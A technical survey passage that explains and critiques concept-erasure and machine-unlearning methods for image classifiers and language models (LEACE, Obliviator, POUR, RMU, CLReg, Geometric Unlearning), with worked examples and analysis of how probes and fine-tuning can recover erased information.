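Many linear maps make the class means equal, including one that sends everything to zero. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the representations least:

$$r(x) = x - S^{+}\,\Pi\,S\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Read from right to left, the map first subtracts the overall mean from $x$. It then multiplies by $S$, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of $X$, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. Next, $\Pi$ keeps only the component in the directions where the class means differ, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Finally, the map subtracts the result from $x$. With $k$ classes, this removes at most $k-1$ dimensions.

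For two classes whose means differ by $d$, and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - d\;\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}.$$

The map moves each point along $d$ by an amount that depends on the point's inner product with $\Sigma^{-1}d$. An orthogonal projection would use $d$ in both places, so LEACE is in general an oblique projection.

A small example shows the difference. Let $u$ be a useful quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. The network represents an input as $(u+1, u)$ if it belongs to class A and $(u-1, u)$ if it belongs to class B, and the classes are equally common. The means differ by $(2,0)$. An orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero and gives $(0,u)$, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE gives $(u,u)$, a mean squared change of 1. It removes only the ±1 that marks the class and leaves $u$ in the first coordinate,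 where later layers may use it.

Belrose and colleagues prove that their map makes the smallest possible edit in mean squared distance, whichever inner product defines that distance. The guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear probes on one set of vectors.

### Equal means, separate classes

Suppose half the vectors of class A lie at $(0,2)$ and half at $(0,-2)$, while all those of class B lie at $(0,0)$. Both classes have mean $(0,0)$, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can't improve on a constant, and LEACE leaves every point where it is because there is no difference between the means to remove. Yet checking whether the absolute value of the second coordinate exceeds 1 identifies the class of every point.

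If the classes are equally common, the linear rule "class A if the second coordinate is above 1" is still right 75% of the time here, compared with 50% for a constant guess. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Ordinary probe training would not find this rule, but a search over thresholds would.

Later layers of a network can also undo the erasure. Two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can compute the absolute value of the second coordinate as $\max(x_2,0)+\max(-x_2,0)$. After that layer, the class means are 2 and 0, so a linear probe works again. Belrose and colleagues address this with *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, each time to the output of the edited layer below. This protects every layer against linear probes, but not against nonlinear ones.

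An erased concept can also reappear in the model's head, even if the head is linear, as a language model's is. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) points out that the head's scores are linear in the representation but choosing among them is not, so a linear head can recover information that linear probes can't find, contrary to what previous work had assumed. In the earlier four-point example, one value of the concept lies at two opposite corners of a square and the other value at the remaining two, so the two values have the same mean. A four-class head whose weight vectors point to the corners identifies the corner a point lies in, and therefore its concept value.

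Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the label predicted by a two-class head reveals no more about the concept than the guarded representation allows. Their proof assumes that the representation is guarded against linear rules with a hard threshold, and equal means do not ensure this. In the example with class B at the origin, a two-class head that checks whether the second coordinate exceeds 1 outputs yes only for class A.

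Finally, a developer has to estimate the means and covariances from a sample, so LEACE equalises the sample means exactly but not the true ones. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, 512 coordinates and 5,000 photographs of each class, the true means would still differ by about $\sqrt{2\cdot 512/5000} \approx 0.45$ standard deviations after the edit. The best linear rule would then classify about 59% of new photographs correctly. This leak is small, and an attacker would need a lot of fresh data to find the rule. Ravfogel and colleagues leave exact bounds for finite samples to future work.

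### What it takes to stop nonlinear probes

Matching the covariances as well as the means would handle the example above, but not every case. Suppose class A lies at −1 or 1 with equal probability, while class B lies at 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise at −2 or 2 with equal probability. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but they share no points, so some probe can still tell them apart. Stopping every possible probe requires the representation to be statistically independent of the concept.

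Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to get as close to independence as it can. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which looks for smooth functions of the representation that correlate with functions of the concept, and adds up the squared strengths of these relationships. With a suitable measure of similarity between points, the true HSIC is zero only under independence. An estimate from $n$ examples is

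$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ holds the similarities between representations, $L$ holds the similarities between concept labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. It is large when inputs with similar representations tend to have the same label. Further terms reward the encoder for staying dependent on the original representation and, where labels exist, on the task that the representation should still serve.

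One of the test sets contains short biographies, each labelled with a profession and a gender. Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator until the best of several nonlinear classifiers predicted gender about as accurately as always guessing the more common one. On this dataset and two sets of tweets, the best earlier method had stalled 8 to 14 percentage points above that level.

Erasing a concept also removes other information, and the amount varies a lot. When profession labels were available, Obliviator erased gender from the representations of DeepSeek-LLM-7B with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. The loss was larger for BERT, an older and smaller model, and when profession labels were unavailable. Losses also grew when the sample was skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were not. Akbari and colleagues infer that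 the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model represents the two attributes together, rather than a fixed link between them in the world.

A newer method preserves more of the other information in the representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder that turns $x$ into an erased vector $z$ and a decoder that reconstructs $x$ from $z$ and the concept label $c$. Because the decoder receives the label separately, $z$ doesn't need to contain it. The loss adds the reconstruction error to an HSIC penalty between $z$ and $c$. On BERT's representations of the biographies, with gender prediction near chance, profession accuracy was about 74% with this method, compared with about 61% for Obliviator with profession labels and 56% without them.

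Simai and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They assume that a concept $C$ and all other content $U$ are independent and together determine $X$ without loss. If $Z$ is independent of $C$ and the decoder rebuilds $X$ perfectly, then

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) = H(Z\mid C) = H(X\mid C) = H(U).$$

The first step holds because $X$ determines $Z$, the second because $Z$ is independent of $C$, and the third because $X$ and $Z$ determine each other once $C$ is known. So $Z$ keeps everything in $X$ except the concept.

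The protection against probes follows directly from the assumption that $Z$ is independent of $C$. The theorem shows that this protection is possible without losing anything else. Simai and colleagues note that training on a finite sample may not reach these ideal conditions. The assumption that $U$ and $C$ are independent also fails for the biographies, where profession and gender are correlated, so some loss is unavoidable there.

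Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, take a more empirical approach. They train a small neural network (a probe) to predict the concept, then move each representation in the direction that weakens the prediction. Before each move, they find the nearest unedited representations, compute the main directions in which these vary, and discard any part of the move that lies outside those directions. They also limit the move's length to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. Both restrictions are meant to keep edited vectors where natural ones lie, and so avoid damaging other information. Every eight rounds they train a new probe, which may detect traces of the concept that the last one missed.

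The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the covariances of the two classes differ most. In the example with class B at the origin, the second step removes the second coordinate and merges the classes completely.

Avitan and colleagues tested erasing gender, sycophancy and safety labels from 13 language models, giving 39 combinations of model and label. They trained a new nonlinear probe after each edit and allowed accuracy on another attribute to fall by at most three points. After LEACE, the probe was still 18.6 points more accurate on average than always guessing the most common label. After MANCE++, the average advantage was 0.0 points across the 37 combinations where the method stayed within the limit. Without the restriction to natural directions, it was 9.8 points, which is good evidence that the restriction helps.

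The zero is probably a little too low, because Avitan and colleagues chose the editing round with the lowest leakage on the same test examples that they report. Their comparison with Obliviator is also hard to use because two of their tables disagree. Obliviator is within the three-point limit in 13 of the 39 combinations, with no leakage, in one table, and in all 39, with 4.0 points of leakage, in the other. They describe their results as measurements with a particular probe, not as guarantees.

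### Projecting a class out of a classifier

All these methods edit vectors that the network has already computed. That may be enough for a company that runs the model itself, but if the company releases the weights, anyone can skip the edit and read the original vectors.

Le and colleagues' method POUR comes in two versions, and the simpler one has this weakness. POUR-P takes the head's weight vector $w_u$ for the forgotten class and inserts a projection after the last hidden layer:

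$$P = I - \frac{w_u w_u^{\top}}{\lVert w_u\rVert^2}.$$

On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept 95.0% accuracy on the others. But it left the layers below unchanged, and an attack that uses the representations to guess which photographs were in the training set succeeded 56.7% of the time both before and after.

The argument for this projection relies on neural collapse. In a fully collapsed classifier, the class centres are equally spaced and form a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. The ten centres, measured from their overall average, can be written as unit vectors $v_i$. The projection sends the forgotten centre $v_u$ to the origin and turns each of the others into $v_i + v_u/9$, because $w_u$ points the same way as $v_u$. These nine vectors have squared length 80/81 and inner products of −10/81, so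 the cosine between any two is −1/8 and they form the regular simplex for nine classes.

Le and colleagues use this to prove that POUR-P is optimal, assuming neural collapse, equally common classes, and round Gaussian clusters that all have the same spread, which is small compared with the distances between their centres. Under these assumptions, the projected network classifies the retained classes as well as any classifier could, and the centres of those classes match a retrained network's up to rotation and scale. Given a photograph of the forgotten class, the projected network assigns the same probability to every retained class.

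Their further conclusion, that the representations as a whole are equivalent to a retrained network's, doesn't follow for the forgotten class, because nothing in retraining would place airplanes at the origin. Their own measurements of POUR-D, the second version, support this. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its representations of retained photographs scored 0.94 against the retrained network's. Its representations of the forgotten class scored 0.31, barely above the original network's 0.26 and well below the 0.63 reached by simply fine-tuning on the retain set.

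POUR-D addresses the problem of the unchanged layers by training the network itself to produce the projected vectors on the forget set. It minimises $\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x)-P\,h_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$. This left 0.4% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 92.9% on the other classes. On CIFAR-100, where the classes are more entangled, accuracy on the other classes fell from 77.7% to 73.4%.

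Even under ideal neural collapse, projection doesn't hide the forgotten class from all linear probes. After the projection, the nine retained centres average to the origin, which is also the forgotten class's centre. By Belrose and colleagues' theorem, the label "airplane or not" is therefore linearly guarded, but the ten-way label isn't, because the ten centres are all different.

Four classes are enough to check this by hand. After projection and rescaling, the retained classes lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the forgotten class lies at (0, 0). No straight line separates the origin from all three other points, so a linear probe with only two outputs, forgotten and retained, fails. A linear probe with one output per class can identify all four. For example, a new head can use each retained class's coordinates as that class's weight vector, and give the forgotten class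 zero weights and an offset of 0.5. At the origin, the retained classes all score 0 and the forgotten class scores 0.5. At (1, 0), the retained class located there scores 1, the other two score −0.5, and the forgotten class scores 0.5. The correct class also scores highest at the other two points.

### Tying the head to the class means

In an ordinary network, unlearning can leave the mean representation of the forgotten class in place and turn the head's weight vector for that class away from it. Gao and colleagues prove that when gradient ascent is combined with a retain loss, under neural collapse and with the means held fixed, the best weight vector for the forgotten class points in exactly the opposite direction to the class's mean. To prevent this, they replace each class's weight vector with the current mean of its representations and then run existing unlearning methods, so that the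 output can change only if the representations do.

The table gives the percentage of forgotten-class photographs that the networks and new linear probes identified. The CIFAR-10 networks had to forget one class, and the Tiny-ImageNet networks had to forget 20 of 200.

| Network | CIFAR-10: output | Linear probe | Tiny-ImageNet: output | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, class-mean head | 80.7 | 85.7 | 22.2 | 36.6 |
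| SalUn, class-mean head | 78.1 | 84.7 | 32.7 | 46.1 |
| NegGrad+, class-mean head | 54.5 | 68.0 | 41.4 | 53.8 |
| SCRUB, class-mean head | 33.8 | 60.7 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| UNSIR, class-mean head | 12.9 | 31.2 | 14.4 | 23.0 |
| Retrained, ordinary head | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 30.4 |

Gao and colleagues state that these variants consistently leave less for a probe to find than retraining does, but only UNSIR does so on both datasets here. With random labels or SalUn, the CIFAR-10 networks still recognise about four fifths of the class they were meant to forget, so most of these methods' earlier success evidently came from changing the head. UNSIR's result is impressive because the probe finds less than half as much on CIFAR-10 as in a retrained network, while accuracy on the retained classes falls by only about two points. Class means don't provide a guarantee here, though, because the objective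 doesn't force the forgotten class's mean to coincide with the others.

### Projecting at every layer

*FG-OrIU* applies the idea to all layers and to a series of deletion requests. At each layer it collects the vectors of the forgotten classes and uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of their squared length. It does the same for the retained classes. Let $P_f$ and $P_r$ be the projections onto these two subspaces. Training then minimises

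$$L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{\ell} \lVert P_f h_f\rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{\ell} \lVert h_r - P_r h_r\rVert^2$$

over the layers $\ell$, where $h_f$ and $h_r$ are the current representations of forgotten and retained photographs. The middle term pushes forgotten photographs out of their old subspace, and the last one keeps retained photographs in theirs. When a new request arrives, the method adds the new class's directions to the forget subspace and removes any overlap from the retain subspace.

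It also filters the gradients, keeping the part inside the forget subspace and then removing the part of that in the retain subspace. The paper's formula doesn't quite match this description, because it subtracts both the part outside the forget subspace and the part inside the retain subspace from the original gradient. This would reverse the update along any retained direction perpendicular to the forget subspace instead of cancelling it.

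The loss alone can't ensure that the resulting forgetting is irreversible, although *FG-OrIU* presents it that way. If every airplane vector moves from the first coordinate axis to a second axis that no other class uses, the forget term drops to zero, but a probe can still identify airplanes by the second coordinate.

### Why do two probes disagree so much?

Pathak and Das (2026), in *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, report the strongest result for projection. Their method, GPPU, averages each photograph's representation $h$ with its eight nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean of these averaged vectors over the forgotten class and scales it to length one, which gives a direction $g$. Finally, it fine-tunes the last layers to minimise $\langle h,g\rangle^2$ on the forget set, together with the usual loss on the retain set. A ResNet's last representation has no negative entries,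 so when most entries of $g$ are positive, there are few ways to bring $\langle h,g\rangle$ to zero other than shrinking $h$.

After GPPU, a new linear probe identified only 10.15% of airplanes on CIFAR-10 and 1.08% of the forgotten class on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.12% and 87.45% before. Pathak and Das conclude that GPPU irreversibly destroys the class's linear structure. POUR removes a very similar direction, but after POUR, Yong and colleagues' linear probes still reached 70% to 83%.

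Like Pathak and Das, Gao and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, froze the network, and trained a new linear classifier (a probe) on its last hidden layer. The two groups' original networks scored almost the same, at 94% and 95%. But after unlearning with SalUn, Gao and colleagues' probe identified 92.6% of the forgotten class, while Pathak and Das's identified 16.35%. SalUn involves no projection, so the disagreement must come largely from how the two groups ran the unlearning or the probes.

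The number of outputs doesn't seem to explain the result. Pathak and Das describe their probe as separating the forgotten class from the retained ones, which suggests two outputs, and such a probe fails on a class at the centre of the others. But their 10% accuracy on airplanes is the chance level for ten outputs. A two-output probe that had learned nothing would score 0% if it always chose the larger group, or 50% if it guessed at random. Having two outputs also wouldn't explain the result for SalUn, which left the forgotten class in a tight cluster of its own in the tests described earlier.

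A more useful clue is how closely the probe's accuracy follows that of the unlearned networks' own outputs. On CIFAR-10, Pathak and Das report 27% for both the outputs and the probe after gradient ascent, and 14% for the outputs and 16% for the probe after SalUn. On CIFAR-100, the probe was less accurate than the outputs for both methods. The output figures come from a larger ResNet and, on CIFAR-10, from a different forgotten class, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, a well-trained probe should generally do at least as well as the old head, which is also a linear rule on the same vectors. Perhaps their probe was trained too little, or on too few labelled photographs of the forgotten class.

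Other measurements in the same study also make a score of 10% surprising. The mean airplane vector moved further from most of the retained classes' means, so the ten-way label is not linearly guarded. Plots of the representations show the airplanes only partly dispersed. Pathak and Das did not compare their network with a retrained one, and in Gao and colleagues' test even a retrained network scored far above 10%.

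For now, the higher figures seem the better guide to what projection achieves, including the 62% that Gao and colleagues' probe recovered after a different projection method. Fitting the same ten-way probe exactly, by least squares, to networks unlearned with either GPPU or SalUn and to a retrained network could settle the matter. If the probe recovered about 90% after SalUn and still only 10% after GPPU, Pathak and Das's claim would be much more convincing.

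## How are a language model's hidden states moved away from forgotten material?

Most representation-level methods for language models train the model to move the hidden states of text it should forget toward a chosen target, while a second loss keeps the hidden states of retained text close to their original values. They use a target because the text to be forgotten doesn't form a class cluster that could be collapsed or projected out. The choice of target affects how the model answers questions about the forgotten material and how much of that material a probe could still recover from the hidden states.

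### A random point

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) dates from 2024 and uses a random vector as the destination. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

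Here $h$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, $h_0$ is the same state in a frozen copy of the original model, $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets the length of the target. In the main experiment on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 32 layers, the loss uses the hidden state at layer 7, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. Training changes only layers 5, 6 and 7.

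If training succeeds completely, layer 7 outputs the same vector for every token of a forgotten passage. The later layers then have no information to distinguish one question from another, so the model gives wrong or meaningless answers. Dang and colleagues confirmed that the model also becomes less confident, giving lower scores to its top tokens.

For the same reason, RMU resists automated attacks that search for odd strings to add to a prompt. These attacks follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the prompt's tokens. If the hidden state hardly depends on the prompt, the gradient is close to zero and gives the search almost no guidance. The failure of such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

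The other 29 layers keep their original weights. The first four compute exactly what they did before, so a probe there would find the same information as in the original model. The layers above the seventh keep any knowledge stored in their weights but no longer receive the input that would normally draw it out. This may partly explain why Reisizadeh and colleagues' generative probes recovered more from RMU than from NPO.

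The direction of the random target $u$ is also not fully random. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), each entry of $u$ is drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so none is negative. In a high-dimensional space, two such vectors have an expected cosine of about $(1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75$, an angle of 41 degrees, whereas two vectors with truly random directions would be almost perpendicular.

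### Why the length of the target matters

Dang and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and moved the loss from layer to layer. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10, where the hidden states for forgotten text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. It was ineffective from layer 11 onwards, where the states started out longer than 6.5 and their length didn't change.

This failure probably occurs because a transformer's hidden state is a running sum to which each layer adds its output. The three trained layers can reach a long target by adding one vector large enough to outweigh the rest of the sum, but to reach a short target they have to cancel what all the earlier layers added, which differs from text to text. The loss formula alone doesn't explain the failure, because its gradient, $2(h - cu)$, also pulls a long vector towards a shorter target.

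Adaptive RMU, the variant that Dang and colleagues propose, makes the target a fixed multiple of each text's original length:

$$\lVert h(x) - \beta\,\lVert h_0(x)\rVert\,u\rVert^2$$

With $\beta = 5$, the target is always five times as long as the state it replaces. This lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by an average of 13.1 points more than RMU did in layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6 points more in the later layers. Since RMU had little effect in the later layers, accuracy there probably remained well above the 25% expected from guessing. The variant is also slightly less uniform than RMU, because it sends states of different lengths to different points along one line. A probe could still be used to recover those original lengths.

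### Choosing which coordinates to move

RMU treats all coordinates of the hidden state alike, including those that retained text also uses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, instead give each coordinate a weight based on its average activation on forgotten text, $v_f$, and on retained text, $v_r$. In the version that worked best, the weight is

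$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right),$$

which they divide by its largest value. (Activations can be negative, so the formula presumably uses their absolute values.) A coordinate three times as active on forgotten text gets a weight of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ before this division, and one that is equally active on both gets 0.69. The target for each coordinate is its weight times a constant, with a random plus or minus sign.

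The SRMU method is less selective than its name implies. On forgotten text, the loss pushes even low-weight coordinates away from their original values, because their targets are near zero.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The retained text came either from Wikipedia or from the same field as the forgotten text. Retained text from the same field is much more entangled with the forgotten text.

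| Model | Wikipedia: MMLU | Biology | Cyber | Same field: MMLU | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 |
| RMU | 56.9 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 41.1 |
| Adaptive RMU | 55.0 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 37.7 |
| SRMU | 57.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 52.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |

The three methods perform similarly when the retained text is Wikipedia. When it comes from the same field as the material to be forgotten, all three remove much less of that material and lower MMLU scores more. SRMU is better by about ten points on biology, but on cybersecurity it beats Adaptive RMU by less than one point.

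The random signs seem to contribute little. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with random values between 0 and 1, as in RMU, MMLU accuracy was 56.7% instead of 57.1%, and average accuracy on the hazardous questions was 27.6% instead of 27.2%. Removing the weights lowered MMLU accuracy to 51.7% but also made the target longer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing coordinates. They ran these tests only with Wikipedia as the retained text, where there was little room for improvement.

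Setting the whole target to zero barely affected accuracy on the hazardous questions, possibly because later layers rescale their input, so shrinking a state without changing its direction has little effect on their output. Shrinking representations to zero worked well for image classifiers, but it may therefore not work in the middle layers of a language model.

### Pushing forgotten text away from retained text

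CLReg, by Tang and Khanna, adds a contrastive loss to an existing output-level unlearning method. The loss moves the hidden states of forgotten texts away from those of retained texts, rather than toward a fixed target.

For each forgotten text, CLReg takes the averaged, unit-length vector at the last layer as an *anchor* $a$. The *positive* $p$ is the vector of a second version of the same text. On TOFU, a language model creates this version by paraphrasing the question. CLReg then applies dropout to both vectors, setting a separate random selection of numbers in each to zero. MUSE has no paraphrases, so its two versions differ only in dropout. The *negatives* $n$ are the vectors of 32 retained texts.

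With $s$ for cosine similarity and a constant $\tau$, the loss for one anchor and one negative is

$$\ell = -2\tau\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s(a,p) - s(a,n)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the anchor becomes more similar to its paraphrase than to the retained text. A gradient step on the anchor gives

$$a' = a + k\,(p-n), \qquad k = 2\eta\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s(a,p)-s(a,n)}{\tau}\right),$$

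with step size $\eta$. The factor $k$ is larger when the retained text is more similar to the anchor, so the closest retained texts push hardest.

For example, suppose the anchor is $a = (1, 0)$, the paraphrase is $p = (0.8, 0.6)$, the retained text is $n = (0.8, -0.6)$, and $k = 0.1$. The anchor's inner product with each of the other two is initially 0.8. The step moves the anchor to $(1, 0.12)$, which raises its inner product with the paraphrase to 0.872 and lowers its inner product with the retained text to 0.728.

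Tang and Khanna prove that the inner product with the retained text always falls if $p$ and $n$ differ, because it changes by $k(\langle p,n\rangle - 1)$. They conclude that the cosine similarity also falls, but this doesn't follow, because $a'$ no longer has length one. For example, if the retained text is at $n = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the paraphrase is just beyond it at $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, the step moves the anchor to $(0.98, 0.02)$. The inner product with $n$ falls from 0.8 to 0.796, but the cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.812, because the anchor has to turn towards $n$ to approach $p$.

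With 32 negatives, the step pushes the anchor away from their weighted average $\bar n$. The inner product with this average falls only if

$$\cos(p,\bar n) < \lVert\bar n\rVert .$$

An average of unit vectors that point in different directions has length less than one, so this condition can fail. Tang and Khanna checked it during training, and it held for 16,660 of 17,728 anchor updates (94%). The cosine averaged 0.34 and the length of $\bar n$ averaged 0.56. This is evidence that the loss usually pushes in the intended direction. However, the check also concerns inner products, and it assumes that each vector can move alone, while in a real model a change in the weights moves the anchor, paraphrase and negatives together.

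### What CLReg achieves

Tang and Khanna added CLReg to five output-level methods and tested each combination on TOFU with two model sizes, on MUSE's news articles and books, and on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Their overall score, which combines forgetting with performance on retained material, improved in all 25 cases, by amounts ranging from under 0.01 to 0.33. For SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the score rose from 0.774 to 0.813 on TOFU with the larger model and from 0.461 to 0.572 on the news articles.

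A gain in every case is less surprising because, for each combination, the researchers chose the best of up to 20 CLReg settings after first tuning the method without it. Still, on TOFU, 14 of 16 combinations of loss type and model beat the version without CLReg for NPO and SimNPO. The improvement is clearly real with SimNPO on the smaller model, where the gain was 0.100 across three random seeds and varied by only 0.003.

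A model can also score well by replying with gibberish, because the score rewards failure to reproduce the forgotten answer. At the default strength, SimNPO with CLReg often repeated itself when asked about the forgotten authors. A gibberish classifier gave its answers an average probability of 0.585 of being clean text, compared with 0.868 without CLReg. At 30% of the default strength, the average was 0.887 and most of the gain in score remained.

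The hidden states moved as intended. Tang and Khanna measured entanglement as the spread within the forgotten and retained groups, divided by the separation between their centres. Entanglement fell from 92.2 to 11.1 in the best case, which was SimNPO on the news articles. On the larger TOFU model, it fell from 20.2 to 5.9.

In one experiment, Tang and Khanna separated the effect of the geometry from that of extra training. They trained for five epochs (passes over the data) with only CLReg and a retain loss, then for ten with SimNPO and no CLReg. This scored 0.771, compared with 0.734 for 15 epochs of SimNPO alone. With NPO in place of SimNPO, the scores were 0.704 and 0.654. Moving the two groups apart first therefore seems to make later forgetting easier.

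But CLReg also makes the forgotten material easier to identify. MUSE's privacy score is zero when a membership attack, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, does as well on the unlearned model as on a reference model retrained without the forgotten passages. The score is negative when the unlearned model still gives those passages too high a probability, and positive when it gives them too low a probability. On the news articles, adding CLReg to SimNPO moved the score from −90.6 to 88.7. Someone could therefore look for the removed articles by searching for text to which the model gives an unusually low probability.

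### Does the separation survive fine-tuning?

If CLReg only moved the knowledge elsewhere, a little fine-tuning might bring it back. Tang and Khanna tested this on the smaller TOFU model by training each unlearned version on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions for 64 steps. At several points during training, they measured the probability of the correct answers to all 400 questions and calculated what share of the gap between the unlearned and original models had closed. They averaged these shares into a score, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full and immediate recovery.

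| Method | Alone | With CLReg |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO (mean of three seeds) | 0.329 | 0.228 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.383 | 0.130 |
| NPO | 0.068 | 0.077 |

Without CLReg, SimNPO closed 53% of the gap within 32 steps. Adding CLReg slowed recovery in all three seeds, by 0.101 on average, and had a larger effect on gradient ascent. NPO hardly recovered with or without CLReg, and the little recovery it showed might come mostly from the 40 questions used in the attack, which make up a tenth of the test.

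Strengthening CLReg did not help. In one seed of SimNPO, the recovery figure rose from 0.212 at 0.3 times the default strength to 0.241 at the default and 0.251 at twice the default. Separation is therefore less closely linked to resistance than the headline comparison suggests. Tang and Khanna conclude that CLReg slows relearning but doesn't prevent it, which fits these results.

### A region where the model declines to answer

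A model that already declines some questions has hidden states that lead to a refusal. LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), sends forgotten questions towards these states. As *TULIP* writes it out, LUNAR computes the difference between two averages,

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{declined}}[h_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[h_0(x)],$$

and trains the model to move each forgotten question from $h_0(x)$ to $h_0(x) + c\,r$. The declined prompts might be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. With $c = 1$, the centre of the forgotten questions lands on the centre of the declined ones.

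This target adds the same vector to the hidden state of every forgotten question, as in the earlier example of adding (10, 10) to two states, so a linear probe at that layer would need only a new threshold to keep working. LUNAR can change the model's reply very effectively, but even if training reached the target exactly, it would not erase any information at the layer where the loss is applied.

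An early version of Li and colleagues' WMDP paper also used a shift. To build it, they subtracted the hidden state for "You are an expert at penetration testing" from the one for "You are a novice at penetration testing", and did the same for other topics. On Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and cybersecurity accuracy from 42.9% to 24.9%. Linear probes then found little information about the right option, but this doesn't show that the shifted layer lost anything, because later layers may normally work out which option is right and a shifted input could stop them.

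Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, an ICML 2026 paper, give the refusal region more structure. Their method, Geometric Unlearning, needs no original training data, only the name of the person or topic to forget. It works in three steps:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers with a refusal or "I'm not sure", and record their hidden states in the last two layers. For each layer, compute the mean $\mu$ and the four principal components. These four directions define the *safe-behaviour subspace*.
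2. Write prompts that mention the target's name in many contexts, such as biographies and comparisons. Average the hidden states of the tokens around the name to get $z$.
3. Train the model to move $z$ towards $\mu$, and to keep whatever difference remains inside the subspace.

Let $d = z - \mu$, and split it into a part inside the subspace and a part outside. One loss is $\lVert d\rVert^2$. The other flips the sign of the outside part to get a reflected vector $d'$, and penalises the angle between $d$ and $d'$:

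$$1-\cos(d,d') = \frac{2\,\lVert d_{\text{out}}\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

If $d = (3,4)$ and only the first coordinate lies inside, then $d' = (3,-4)$. The cosine is $(9-16)/25 = -0.28$, so the loss is 1.28, which equals $2\cdot 16/25$. Two further losses compare the model's predictions with the original model's, one on the other tokens of the same prompts and one on prompts about other people, some with similar names.

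The first loss alone would send every prompt about the target to the point $\mu$. The subspace matters only because training stops before this happens. Tan and colleagues support the choice of a small subspace by showing that 16 directions capture 98% of the variation among the safe prompts. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of prompts, since $N$ prompts can vary in at most $N-1$ directions.

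### Erasure or a learned refusal?

When Tan and colleagues tested the method on TOFU with 20 authors to forget, the model expressed uncertainty, as intended, instead of inventing an answer. In contrast, the CLReg models refused none of the 400 forgotten questions. On LLaMA2-7B, overlap with the correct answers fell to 0.058, general performance dropped by only 0.025, and the privacy score was −1.5, very close to the retrained reference.

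The results on LLaMA3.2-1B look much more like a learned refusal. When the model answered freely, overlap with the correct answer was 0.06, lower than for any other method except gradient ascent, which had ruined the model. But Tan and colleagues also report extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs to be given less of an answer before it can complete the rest. Geometric Unlearning scored 0.172, while the six other methods scored between 0.032 and 0.099. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned to begin its reply with "I'm not sure", because supplying the first words of the answer bypasses the refusal.

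With the loss on the first or middle layers, extraction strength was still about 0.5 after 40 epochs. It fell below 0.2 only with the loss on the last layers, close to the model's output. The middle layers may therefore still encode the facts, which a generative probe could check. Tan and colleagues write that the method doesn't certify complete erasure and may work less well for aliases, other languages and indirect mentions of the target.

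Geometric Unlearning has an advantage when the original data is unavailable. When Tan and colleagues gave the other methods the same synthetic prompts, five of them left extraction strength between 0.51 and 0.70, and gradient ascent reached 0.112 only by badly damaging the model. The method may be enough for a company that wants its assistant to stop discussing a private individual, but not if someone will get the model's weights.

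### Restricting the weights instead of moving the states

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) starts from the problem that hazardous and legitimate questions in fields such as cybersecurity have very similar hidden states. The method uses the geometry of these states only to limit which weight changes are possible, and does not move the states toward a chosen target.

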